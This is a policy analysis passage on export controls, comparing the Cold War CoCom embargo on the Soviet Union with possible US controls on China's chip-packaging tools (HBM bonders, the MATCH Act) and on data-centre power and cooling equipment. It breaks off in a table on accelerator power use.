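| Intelligence agencies, 1983 | Military technology | About 5 years, and up to 15 in some areas of computing |
| CIA, 1985 | Computers | At least 3 years in internal memory, more than 10 in magnetic storage |
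| National Academies panel, 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5 to 10 years |

The controls can account for only part of the lead these figures measure. Mountain credited the controls with contributing to the American lead in electronics, which leaves open how much they contributed. The Pentagon's analysts attributed the shrinking lead in microelectronics to Soviet acquisitions. They had good evidence of what Soviet buyers and spies had obtained, but Soviet engineers were also doing their own research, which presumably explains some of the gain.

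The estimates also disagree. If the United States was 10 to 12 years ahead in the mid-1970s, Mountain's figure for 1978 looks far too low. Mountain and the Pentagon may have measured different things, such as the first working laboratory chip and mass production. In 1983 the intelligence agencies believed the Soviet Union had narrowed the gap in nearly all key technologies. Four years later the National Academies panel, which also saw classified intelligence, found the gap did not appear to be closing and might be widening. The panel made an exception for weapons in service, some of which were as modern as the West's. Moscow spent heavily on them, and the Pentagon was slow to buy new ones.

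Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Western technology in Soviet industry, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay Soviet progress. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1987 report, gives that judgment some support. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviet Union was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology it obtained illegally. The panel inferred that controls slowed such a determined and well-funded buyer and raised its costs, but rarely stopped it. The panel did not know how much late deliveries had delayed new weapons.

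The Office of the Secretary of Defense had some evidence that Western technology cut up to two years from Soviet weapons research that was well advanced, and as much as five years from projects at an early stage. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter alone had saved them about five years. Yet the Soviet Union took about as long as before to bring advanced weapons into service, because it used the savings to improve the weapons and develop more of them. Spies obtained many of the most valuable documents, and export licensing does little to stop espionage.

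### Who had a stake in the answer?

The Pentagon wanted tighter controls and was in a long dispute with the Commerce Department, which also had to promote exports. Evidence of large Soviet gains helped the Pentagon's case, although it could also show that the existing controls were failing. The CIA seems to have written the white paper that the Pentagon released. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), when he sent copies to a Senate aide and to the Heritage Foundation, which favoured strict controls. He wrote that the document did not identify its authors but that the reader might "find the graphics and style familiar".

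Critics of the National Academies panel pointed to its business members, who included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* quotes Richard Perle of the Pentagon dismissing the report as the comments of "a group of largely interested parties". But the panel was the most mixed group to study the question. A former Air Force chief of staff chaired it, its members included a former defense secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency, and the Pentagon paid part of the cost. The newspaper, working from a draft, reported that controls had not significantly improved national security. The published report is more favourable to controls. It finds a "compelling justification" for them but criticises how widely the United States applied them.

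### Did the Soviet economy do most of the work?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the Western technology it needed but could not put it to good use because of central planning. Factory managers had to meet production quotas. Installing a new process meant stopping the line and perhaps missing the quota, and managers gained little if the process worked. New equipment also needed parts and materials from other industries, but Soviet factories had few direct links with one another. Unlike Western firms, Soviet factories did not risk losing customers by ignoring a better method, because their customers had no other supplier.

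Hanson found these problems in the chemical industry, where Western firms legally sold the Soviet Union a good deal of equipment. Soviet managers kept depending on foreign suppliers instead of learning from the imported plants and building their own. Some made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told the operator to use both hands and turn it counterclockwise three times. The chemical industry is the closest the record comes to a test of trade without an embargo, and access to Western equipment did not close the gap there.

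Soviet industry copied IBM's 370 series for its Ryad computers. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying ensured the Soviet Union would lag behind, because Western firms had moved on by the time a copy was ready for production. According to the white paper, newer chips would be even harder to copy, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master each processing step. The CIA did not expect the Soviet Union to have a supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered its first.

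The Pentagon's white paper, however, found that the Soviet Union was far better at assimilating Western technology than American officials had believed. Both findings can be true if the weak point was the civilian economy. The military had the best engineers and first claim on equipment, so it could use a foreign design that an ordinary factory would have wasted. Since the controls were meant to hold back the military, poor absorption in chemical plants is only indirect evidence of their effect.

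The two explanations are also hard to separate because each affected the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet engineers took three years to get a machine despite the controls and another five to copy it. If they could have bought it openly within a year, the controls seem to account for two years of the eight-year delay. But an open sale would also have brought manuals, spare parts and training, which might have cut the copying to three years, and then the controls would account for four. A finding that the Soviet Union absorbed technology badly therefore does not prove that the controls did little, because part of the difficulty may have come from having to learn without the seller's help.

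Analysts disagree about how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry write that it worked "for all intents and purposes", despite its leaks. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union's own system held it back more than CoCom did. Their view better explains why the Soviet Union lagged in so many industries, including ones in which it could buy Western equipment. The case that controls caused a delay is stronger for particular machines. The National Academies panel attributed most of the benefits of controls to a narrow range of products, including equipment for making high-density chips, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments.

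### What did the controls cost?

The United States required licences for far more than that narrow range. The panel estimated that licences covered $62 billion of American exports in 1985, about 40 percent of all non-military manufactured exports. In a sample of about 1,600 applications, about 90 percent were for sales to friendly countries. A third were for goods that a CoCom member could sell to the Soviet bloc without asking the others, and only about 13 percent were for very sensitive items. One American customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

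Exporters reported waiting an average of 54 days for a licence, while Japan usually answered applications for sales to friendly countries in two or three days. The worst cases took years. In March 1983 an American company applied to sell a $450,000 instrument for analysing molecules to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but it contained microprocessors and disk drives that were. The government took 910 days to approve the sale, and in that time a German competitor sold several similar systems to Soviet-bloc customers.

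In the panel's survey of 170 companies, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they preferred to buy from non-American suppliers. Companies that dislike a regulation have reason to overstate its effects, so a change in the rules provides better evidence. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted licensing from about half the categories of laboratory instruments it controlled, and eight months later it restored licensing for many of them. After allowing for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, the panel's consultants found that exports rose about 7 percent above the expected level and then fell 12 percent below it.

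William Finan, a consultant to the panel, used this episode to estimate the cost of controls to the whole economy in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*. He took 10 percent as the typical loss and applied it to goods that needed individual licences for sale to CoCom countries other than Canada. He raised the rate for other Western countries, where exporters reported more trouble. He used half the rate for goods under bulk licences, which covered many shipments at once, and a tenth of it for unlicensed goods in the same industries. For the Soviet bloc, he assumed that American firms would have won about a tenth of the unlicensed trade that Western Europe and Japan were doing there.

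| Loss in 1985 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Sales that the government refused to license | 0.5 |
| Profits on lost exports and foreign sales | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

Finan then assumed that each $1 billion of lost exports eliminated 25,800 jobs, for a total of about 188,000. Using multipliers to include the effect on other businesses, Finan estimated the loss of national output at $17.1 billion, or about 0.4 percent.

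The $9.3 billion is at best a rough guide. Most of it depends on one small industry being typical of the others, and the adjustments for other kinds of trade are largely Finan's judgment. The total also counts some money twice, because it adds the profits on lost exports to the full value of those exports. Lost sales are also different from lost wealth, since workers and factories that miss one order can often do something else. For reasons like these, the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* warns that estimates of lost sales are likely to be an inaccurate measure of the economic burden. But Finan left out long-term damage, such as customers who switched permanently to foreign suppliers, and considered the total conservative.

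Finan calculated the figure by comparing the American system with one in which every CoCom country ran the same controls. It is therefore an estimate of what it cost the United States to be stricter than its allies, and it excludes the cost of CoCom itself. Kuttner, in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique for the Economic Policy Institute, nonetheless repeated the figure as the annual cost of the export control system to American exporters. The panel declined to base its findings on the estimate.

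A 1985 Pentagon study estimated the value of the controls' benefits. It started with about 2,000 licence applications, mostly rejected ones for direct sales to the Soviet bloc, from which experts picked 79 that involved important military technology Soviet engineers could probably have copied. They estimated that these sales would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years and forced the allies to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in response. The National Academies panel objected that the Pentagon had not checked whether the Soviet Union had obtained the same technology elsewhere or could have used it. The panel asked the Pentagon for the supporting data but did not receive them.

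The benefit of about $1 billion a year comes from 79 refusals of sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc, while most of the $9 billion cost comes from licensing trade with friendly countries. The two figures cover different controls, so they are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that the United States could have dropped a large part of its control list at little risk.

The controls also did harm that did not appear in company accounts. The panel found that American re-export rules were damaging relations with many NATO countries, and the pipeline sanctions had already shown how serious such disputes could become. *Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987), a study of the pipeline case based on interviews in Europe and the United States, found that the measurable costs to American business were far above government estimates. Many of the interviewees worked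 in business, so the finding should be discounted somewhat.

### Four tests for controlling equipment

The Cold War cases suggest four questions to ask about any machine before adding it to a control list:

1. Is it specific to the strategic product?
2. Do only countries inside the coalition make it?
3. Would the target need a long time to replace it?
4. Can governments trace it after the sale?

**Is the equipment specific to the product?** The Bryant grinder, which made precision bearings, nearly passes this test, while gear cutters and oil pipe fail it. Controlling general-purpose equipment burdens many harmless buyers for each dangerous one. This is how the American control list came to cover 40 percent of manufactured exports. Officials can misjudge whether equipment is specific, as they did when they licensed fast processors for oil exploration without considering that the processors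 could also be used against submarines.

For controls to work, the equipment must be made only inside the coalition. The United States approved the grinders because a Swiss company sold comparable ones. Coalition members must also be willing to refuse sales. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment, according to Lind and Mastanduno. French officials excused those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. France also kept its turbine makers working for the Siberian pipeline.

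Soviet industry soon replaced the pipe for the Friendship pipeline but struggled for years with gas turbines. The value of a delay also depends on how fast Western technology is improving. The National Academies panel thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to close the gap as long as Western firms kept innovating quickly. A two-year delay therefore matters more for chipmaking tools, which keep improving, than for steel pipe.

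**Traceable after sale.** For years Western governments did not know where the propeller-milling machines or Bruchhausen's chip testers had gone. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom often failed because it could not follow goods after they left the factory. But knowing where a machine is doesn't help much unless the seller can still withhold something. The Soviet navy took two giant floating docks even though they were easy to see. A seller has more influence over a machine that needs regular service or parts from its maker, although a buyer can stock up on spares, as the Soviet Union did for its turbines.

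A control gains almost no time if a neutral country sells the machine or the target can soon build its own. A machine with many civilian uses may still be worth delaying, but the control will cost more and allies will resist it. If nobody can trace the machine, a licence for a civilian buyer offers little protection, so officials have to choose between refusing the sale and accepting the risk of military use.

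The tests come from a small and uneven set of cases, most of them known because they caused a scandal or a political dispute. The cases leave out the machines that Soviet buyers never sought because of the controls, so they may understate what CoCom achieved. They also don't help us decide how much weight each test should carry.

CoCom was also a single regime with one main target, and no country similar to the Soviet Union traded freely with the West. China in the 1950s is a weak comparison because it was much poorer and was at war in Korea when the embargo began. Comparing periods doesn't solve the problem either. Controls loosened during the détente of the 1970s, but Soviet demand for Western technology was already rising because the arms race was coming to depend more on electronics. The Soviet case also can't show how long the same controls would delay a country that is better at absorbing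 foreign technology, as China is today.

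## Would controls on chip-packaging equipment work?

Controls on the most precise packaging machines would probably slow China's production of AI chips for a time, but controls on ordinary machines would mainly reduce allied companies' sales. The United States already restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the etching machines used to make its vertical connections. Chinese companies can still buy most of the machines that thin, stack, join and test dies, and Chinese toolmakers now offer some of their own.

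### How a module comes together

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in an accelerator module comes in stacks, typically of eight to twelve layers, with data carried between layers by thousands of copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias. An etching machine makes the holes by alternately cutting into the silicon with a plasma and coating the walls of each hole, which keeps it narrow as it deepens. Other machines insulate the holes and fill them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that HBM raised data access speeds more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes per second.

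Next, the memory maker glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, because dies a few hundredths of a millimetre thick would otherwise curl or crack. A grinder thins the wafer, and a saw cuts it into dies. Some factories cut with plasma instead of a blade (plasma dicing), which damages the edges less.

A thermocompression bonder then builds the stack. It picks up a die, lines up the solder bumps on its underside with the pads below, and applies heat and pressure until the solder joins them. The maker repeats this for every layer, so errors compound. If a machine attaches each die correctly 99 percent of the time, all twelve dies in a stack will be attached correctly 89 percent of the time (0.99¹²). At 97 percent per die, that figure falls to 69 percent, and the maker has to start 144 stacks to get 100 good ones, instead of 113.

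A manufacturer can still produce chips with a worse bonder, but will waste expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, and the insulating material around the copper pads sticks on contact. Heat then expands the copper until the pads fuse. Without bumps, designers can place connections much closer together and make the stack thinner. But a speck of dust can ruin the bond, so the work needs a room as clean as a chip factory.

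The packager then mounts the stacks and the logic die on the wired slab, or interposer. Early interposers were silicon. Saroha (2026), an analyst at the market research firm Yole Group, expects cheaper types, with wiring in moulded material or thin layers of film, to take market share from silicon. The packager tests the parts before joining them, because one bad stack can ruin a module of good dies, and tests the module again at the end.

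| Step | Machine | Main makers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the vias | Deep silicon etcher | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), AMEC and Naura (China) | Camera chips, motion sensors |
| Thinning | Grinder | Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Phones, bank cards, power electronics |
| Stacking with solder | Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore), Besi (Netherlands) | Some server processors |
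| Stacking without solder | Hybrid bonder | Besi, ASMPT, EV Group (Austria) | Camera chips, flash memory, desktop processors |
| Mounting dies | Die bonder | ASMPT, Besi, Kulicke & Soffa (Singapore and US) | Almost all electronics |
| Testing | Automatic tester | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (US) | Almost all chips |

The thermocompression bonder comes closest to being specific to AI, since HBM makers are its biggest customers. Hybrid bonding attracts more attention, but according to Saroha's slides it is only about to enter memory stacking. Its established uses include AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds memory to processors for gaming PCs and servers. A control on hybrid bonders alone would therefore not affect the process most HBM makers use today.

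### What the rules already cover

The strictest controls apply to the memory itself. Three companies made almost all of the world's HBM in 2023: SK Hynix (53 percent), Samsung (38 percent) and the American firm Micron (9 percent). The two Korean companies use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict their sales too.

The December 2024 rule has a licence exception that allows some sales of memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to CSIS, this means China can still get HBM2, which dates from 2016, but cannot legally get HBM2E or anything later. The seller has to deliver directly to the final user, who must not put the memory in AI chips. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a Bureau of Industry and Security notice to exporters, also sets conditions on the site that will package the memory.

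The same rule restricted tools for making HBM, including the via etchers. Officials tried to restrict only the machines best suited to advanced memory, so that older types could still be sold for making ordinary chips.

Bonders, thinning tools and testers remain in list entries that block sales to North Korea but not to China. However, a separate foreign direct product rule requires a licence for nearly everything in those entries if the buyer has a "footnote 5" mark on the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security gave that mark to 16 companies in 2024, mainly to target firms tied to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

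A control on named buyers is easier to evade than a control on a whole country. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC had set up shell companies and partner firms in China to keep acquiring American equipment. Werner Bruchhausen's Californian companies acquired such equipment for Moscow in the 1970s, but he had to get it out of the United States. Under a control on named buyers, a Chinese shell company can receive a die bonder legally and pass it on to a named buyer within China.

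The allies' lists focus on equipment for making wafers. Japan's 2023 additions covered 23 kinds of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection. The Dutch rules, in CSIS's translation, also define tools by their technology or performance, and their best-known targets are ASML's lithography machines. When CSIS assessed the 2024 rule, South Korea and Singapore had no equivalent controls, and they were not among the 33 countries that Washington exempted from parts of its own. A new American entry for hybrid bonders could therefore apply immediately to ASMPT in Singapore and any Korean maker. To stop Besi's exports from the Netherlands, Washington would have to persuade the Dutch government to restrict them or withdraw the Dutch exemption.

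### A hybrid bonder and an ordinary die bonder

CoCom's 1988 list embargoed computer-controlled die bonders that placed chips to within 50 micrometres, so it did not need to choose between these machines. Many ordinary bonders are that accurate today. The current US entry covers bonders accurate to within 10 micrometres. If the United States applied it to China, it would affect companies that package phone, car and lighting chips, and most of the buyers would be unconnected to AI.

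Hybrid bonders place dies to within a fraction of a micrometre, so a limit based on placement accuracy could separate them cleanly from ordinary machines, much as CoCom used tonnage to separate aircraft presses from small ones. But the limit would not single out AI chips, because makers of camera chips and flash memory need the same precision.

Chinese companies make ordinary die bonders, so a Western embargo on these machines would mostly move orders to Chinese suppliers. The Dutch company Besi pioneered hybrid bonders and leads the market, according to *Hybrid bonding heats up as Canon and LG take on established players* (Raaijmakers, 2025). The number of suppliers is growing. Canon aimed to launch a machine in 2026 and LG in 2028. *Korea's hybrid-bonding push targets Besi* (Raaijmakers, 2026) counted four competing Korean projects, all trying to reduce reliance on Besi. ASML is also entering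 the market, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips.

Every new supplier is another company, and often another government, that has to agree to refuse sales. The American Action Forum puts the American share of value added in chipmaking equipment overall at 41 percent and the European and Japanese shares at 24 percent each, so an agreement among those three can cover most of the industry. South Korea and Singapore matter far more in bonders. Washington has a growing connection to Besi, the market leader, though, because the American toolmaker Applied Materials was due to raise its stake in the company to about 20 percent in October 2026.

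Applied Materials and Besi began working together in 2020. Five years later, DIGITIMES reported, they were still aiming to bring their integrated hybrid-bonding system into high-volume production. LG planned to have a machine ready about three years after entering the market. These timelines are a fair guide to how long a strong engineering company would need to develop a replacement, though a later entrant can avoid some of the leaders' mistakes. Controls on ordinary die bonders would delay China by months at most, since Chinese models are already on sale.

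**Tracing.** Hybrid bonders are expensive, few factories have them, and the maker's engineers usually install and tune them, so a seller should know where each one is. Ordinary bonders are harder to trace because they sell in large numbers and are resold second-hand. But knowing where a bonder is doesn't show how it is being used, because one bought for camera chips can also work on processors. CSIS describes an SMIC site where an enclosed bridge with an overhead track carried wafers between a factory for older chips and one for advanced chips, so that two officially separate factories were in effect one. American regulators later told exporters to treat such links as a warning sign.

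The hybrid bonder does much better than the ordinary one on every criterion except the neutrality of its uses, but a control on it would mostly affect future chips. Hybrid bonding resembles what the Bucy group called a revolutionary advance, and if the next generations of HBM come to require it, an embargo now could be quite valuable. A control on thermocompression bonders would affect current production, but Chinese companies have been free to buy them for years and probably own many.

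### How far China has got

China's large packaging industry is moving quickly into advanced packaging. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, reports that the effort has spread from the country's biggest packaging companies to specialist firms and to startups that design products from several small dies. The lithography controls are part of the motive, because a company that can't shrink its transistors can still make a faster product by joining more dies together.

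The toolmakers are following. AsiaAI.FYI's *China’s Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a newsletter's AI-drafted summary of a report in the Korean newspaper *ETNews*, describes three of them:

- Naura, a broad supplier of chipmaking tools, is developing hybrid bonders.
- AMEC, which specialises in etchers, is working on plasma dicing.
- Hwatsing (also known as HuaHai Qingke) is adapting its wafer-polishing machines for packaging.

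Much of this equipment is still in early validation, when a customer runs trial wafers and compares the results with those from its existing machines. The newsletter advises readers to watch over the next six to twelve months whether customers adopt Naura's bonders and AMEC's dicing tools, but it doesn't predict that they will. Chinese toolmakers have an advantage in hybrid bonding because it depends on flat polishing, clean surfaces and thin films, and they have years of experience with all three.

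Domestic HBM looks weaker. CSIS found that Chinese manufacturers had not mastered HBM2E when the United States banned it, and that Huawei's best processors depended on HBM2E from Samsung. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, has since been developing its own HBM, which requires via etchers, grinders and bonders. The HBM ban has most of the effect, because a Chinese packager without HBM has little to put on an interposer, however good its machines are. Controls on packaging tools would protect the ban by making it harder for CXMT to replace the HBM that Samsung can no longer sell to China.

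Stockpiles also help China, more with machines than with memory. CSIS noted evidence of significant stockpiling after the first controls in 2022. Factories use up stored HBM, but a bonder that a Chinese company buys in 2026 can still be stacking dies in 2030 if the owner has spare parts. Public debate about a new equipment control gives Chinese buyers time to order. An early draft of the main bill in Congress requires officials who want to postpone it to explain how they will prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

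China is also better placed than the Soviet Union was to replace foreign machines, because its toolmakers don't work under central planning. Naura can supply a bonder to a packaging company that competes with many others, collect complaints and build a better one. Chinese policy already directs chipmakers towards domestic tools, even if these perform slightly worse at first, so toolmakers began learning from customers before any embargo on bonders. The Soviet gas ministry had little need for domestic turbines until the sanctions.

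If Chinese companies are going to replace foreign bonders anyway, a control can gain only a short delay. For the same reason, critics probably overstate how much a control would speed up the replacement. The Soviet comparison is also limited, because China's strength in etching, polishing and assembly has not carried over to lithography, where its factories still depend on ASML.

### Parts, repairs and the MATCH Act

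A ban on only finished machines leaves the target country free to build its own from imported parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for its December 2024 rule, pointing to Chinese government funding for domestic toolmakers. It also put some of those toolmakers on the Entity List at the same time, to impair their ability to build equipment.

Congress wants to go further. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics, records that the MATCH Act entered the House on 2 April 2026 and cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April. The aim, according to Senator Ricketts's office's *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), is to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves. Its House sponsor set out the scheme in detail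 in June, when he proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. Under Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*:

- Officials would identify the machines and parts that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume and to a comparable standard. They would have to consider parts such as electrostatic chucks (which hold a wafer flat), lasers, and the radio-frequency generators that power a plasma.
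- Exporters would face a presumption of denial for almost anything they wanted to sell to China's advanced chip factories, or to any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.
- Suppliers would need a licence to install, repair, update or advise on equipment at those sites, in person or remotely.
- Allies would have 240 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would extend its own rules to their exports.

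The definition of a chokepoint narrows the foreign availability test in the 1979 Act to whether the target can make a comparable item. It leaves out whether the target can buy one, and relies on pressure to stop allied suppliers from selling.

For packaging, the direct effect would be small. The June text automatically includes everything in entry 3B001, which covers the best via etchers, but not the entries that cover bonders, thinning tools and testers. Officials could add hybrid bonders, but only until Naura or another Chinese firm began making good ones in volume. The indirect effect could be larger, because Naura and AMEC would lose access to American and allied parts. AMEC's dicing tools and via etchers are plasma machines, which need radio-frequency generators. Bonders rely more on precise motion stages and cameras, which the text doesn't name.

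Parts are also harder to police than machines. Radio-frequency generators have many industrial uses, such as coating glass, and are small enough to fit in a crate. Bruchhausen's small shipments went unnoticed for years.

The servicing rules are the most disputed. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that servicing can bring in as much as 25 percent of a toolmaker's income. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, expects that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing lithography machines obsolete within a few years. Some experts ChinaTalk cites think a year would be enough.

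ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain these machines mostly with Chinese engineers hired locally, and the factories could offer those engineers higher salaries to do the same job. Parts would be harder to replace, but a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. China has no comparable lithography tools, so losing ASML's machines could stop its advanced production for some years.

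These arguments imply that a servicing ban would achieve less in packaging than in lithography. A bonder is a far simpler machine than a lithography scanner, Chinese technicians already run thousands of them, and local firms make many of the parts.

### Current status and the allies' objections

Industry and allied governments have already weakened the bill. The original *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for a policy of denial on servicing. The April revision dropped this, along with a China-wide ban on some advanced etchers, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence package. The negotiated version gives allies 150 days instead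 of 240 and requires licences for servicing. As of 5 December Congress had not passed it, but leaders hoped to hold the final vote before the holiday recess.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year. JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation, not have them imposed. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had also denounced the plan.

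ChinaTalk compares the dispute to the one over the Siberian pipeline, but thinks the allies are less likely to defy Washington this time. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, whereas the 1982 order surprised the Europeans, and the present dispute is mostly about company revenue, not energy security. The comparison seems fair, and it favours the bill's supporters. Still, a government can formally adopt controls and enforce them slowly, as several CoCom members did.

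Supporters have a good answer on fairness. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, an advocacy article, argues that American firms already give up sales that Dutch and Japanese companies can often make instead. Cyril Bath, the American press maker that lost its Soviet order to a French rival in the 1970s, had the same complaint. Matching controls on Dutch and Japanese companies would address it without adding any machines to the American list.

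Allied reluctance matters for packaging controls mainly because allies will cooperate on only so many restrictions. Besi, which makes packaging equipment, and ASML, which makes lithography equipment, are both Dutch. The Dutch government is already in a dispute over lithography controls and has little reason to accept a second restriction on its exporters. Any cooperation it does give is better used on lithography, because China is much further from replacing foreign equipment there.

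A packaging control could still be worth having if it were narrow. It would cover hybrid bonders and the thermocompression bonders that build memory stacks, with a precision limit that exempts ordinary machines, and South Korea and Singapore would have to join from the start. It would slow China's start in HBM, but this benefit shrinks each time a Chinese factory approves a domestic bonder. If Naura's machines pass their trials in 2027, a control that took effect that year would achieve very little.

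## Would controls on power and cooling equipment work?

Controls on power and cooling equipment would probably do little to slow AI development inside China. Chinese companies make nearly all of this equipment, and China adds far more electricity each year than its AI chips could use. American, German and Japanese companies dominate the market for one important item, large gas turbines, but China can generate power in other ways. Controls could matter more for Chinese-linked data centres in other countries, although the chip rules already reach those sites more directly.

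### From the grid to the cold plate

A large data centre usually takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. The main transformer, at the site's own substation, is about as big as a house and can handle 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly 100 megawatts) or more. Smaller transformers serve the individual buildings. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) contains the backup batteries and control electronics.

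AI puts more strain on this equipment than ordinary computing does. The accelerators in a training run start and stop calculating together, so a site's power demand can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Batteries and capacitors smooth the swings. The agency also expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. To carry that much power with less copper, designers are moving to 800-volt direct current, which needs power chips made of silicon carbide and gallium nitride.

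Racks like these are hard to cool with fans, so operators increasingly use liquid-filled metal plates called cold plates. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet containing pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, transfers the heat from the plates to the building's water system. A 140-kilowatt rack needs about 200 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C as it passes through.

| Equipment | Main makers | China's position | Wait for delivery | Uses outside AI |
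|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Local utilities | Builds a very high-voltage line in about 1.5 years | 5 to 10 years in many countries | Any large consumer or power plant |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric, TBEA (China) | About a quarter of world trade in 2023 | 2 to 3 years on average, longer for the largest | Power grids, steelworks, railways |
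| Switchgear | Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens, Eaton, Chint (China) | Large domestic industry | Longer than before 2020 | Nearly every large building |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Makes its own but exports few | About 5 years | Public power plants |
| Batteries | CATL and BYD (China) | About 99% of capacity for the main type | Usually months | Electric cars, grid storage |
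| Cold plates | Cooler Master and AVC (Taiwan), Boyd (US) | Many makers | Usually weeks or months | Supercomputers, lasers |
| CDUs | Vertiv (US), Schneider Electric (France), Delta (Taiwan), Envicool (China) | Several established makers | Usually months | Supercomputers |
| Chillers | Trane and Carrier (US), Daikin (Japan), Gree and Midea (China) | A leading producer of air conditioning | Usually months | Offices, hospitals, factories |

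The battery figure is for lithium iron phosphate, the usual chemistry for stationary batteries. Trade statistics generally group cold plates and CDUs with other heat exchangers and pumps, so China's share is hard to measure. The transformer figure understates China's production because its own grid uses most of the transformers its factories make.

Estimates of the wait for a transformer differ mainly because they cover different sizes. The IEA gives an average of two to three years. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) cites a US Energy Department figure of three to four years for the large units that serve substations and power stations. An industry survey in the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found that lead times had almost doubled since 2021 and prices had risen by around 75 percent since 2019.

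The transformer shortage is largely a shortage of Western factory space. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* cites the research firm Rystad Energy's view that supply is improving as buyers turn to countries with spare manufacturing capacity, including China, Turkey, South Korea and India. An export control on transformers would therefore try to deny China equipment that it sells to customers who can't get it at home.

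### How much power does a less efficient chip need?

Chinese accelerators use more electricity than American ones for the same work, so a shortage of power would in principle hurt China more. Published specifications allow a rough estimate of the difference. Nvidia's B300, a leading accelerator sold since 2025, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a rack of 72 draws about 140 kilowatts. Huawei sells its Ascend 910C in a system of 384 chips, which performs about 300,000 trillion operations a second and draws about 560 kilowatts. The calculation below adds 20 percent to both power figures for cooling and electrical losses.

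| | 100,000 Nvidia B300s | The same computing on Huawei 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | About 320,000 |
| Power for the computers | 194 megawatts | 467 megawatts |
| Power including cooling and losses | 233 megawatts | 560 megawatts |
| Share of one year's growth in China's electricity use | 0.4% | 1% |

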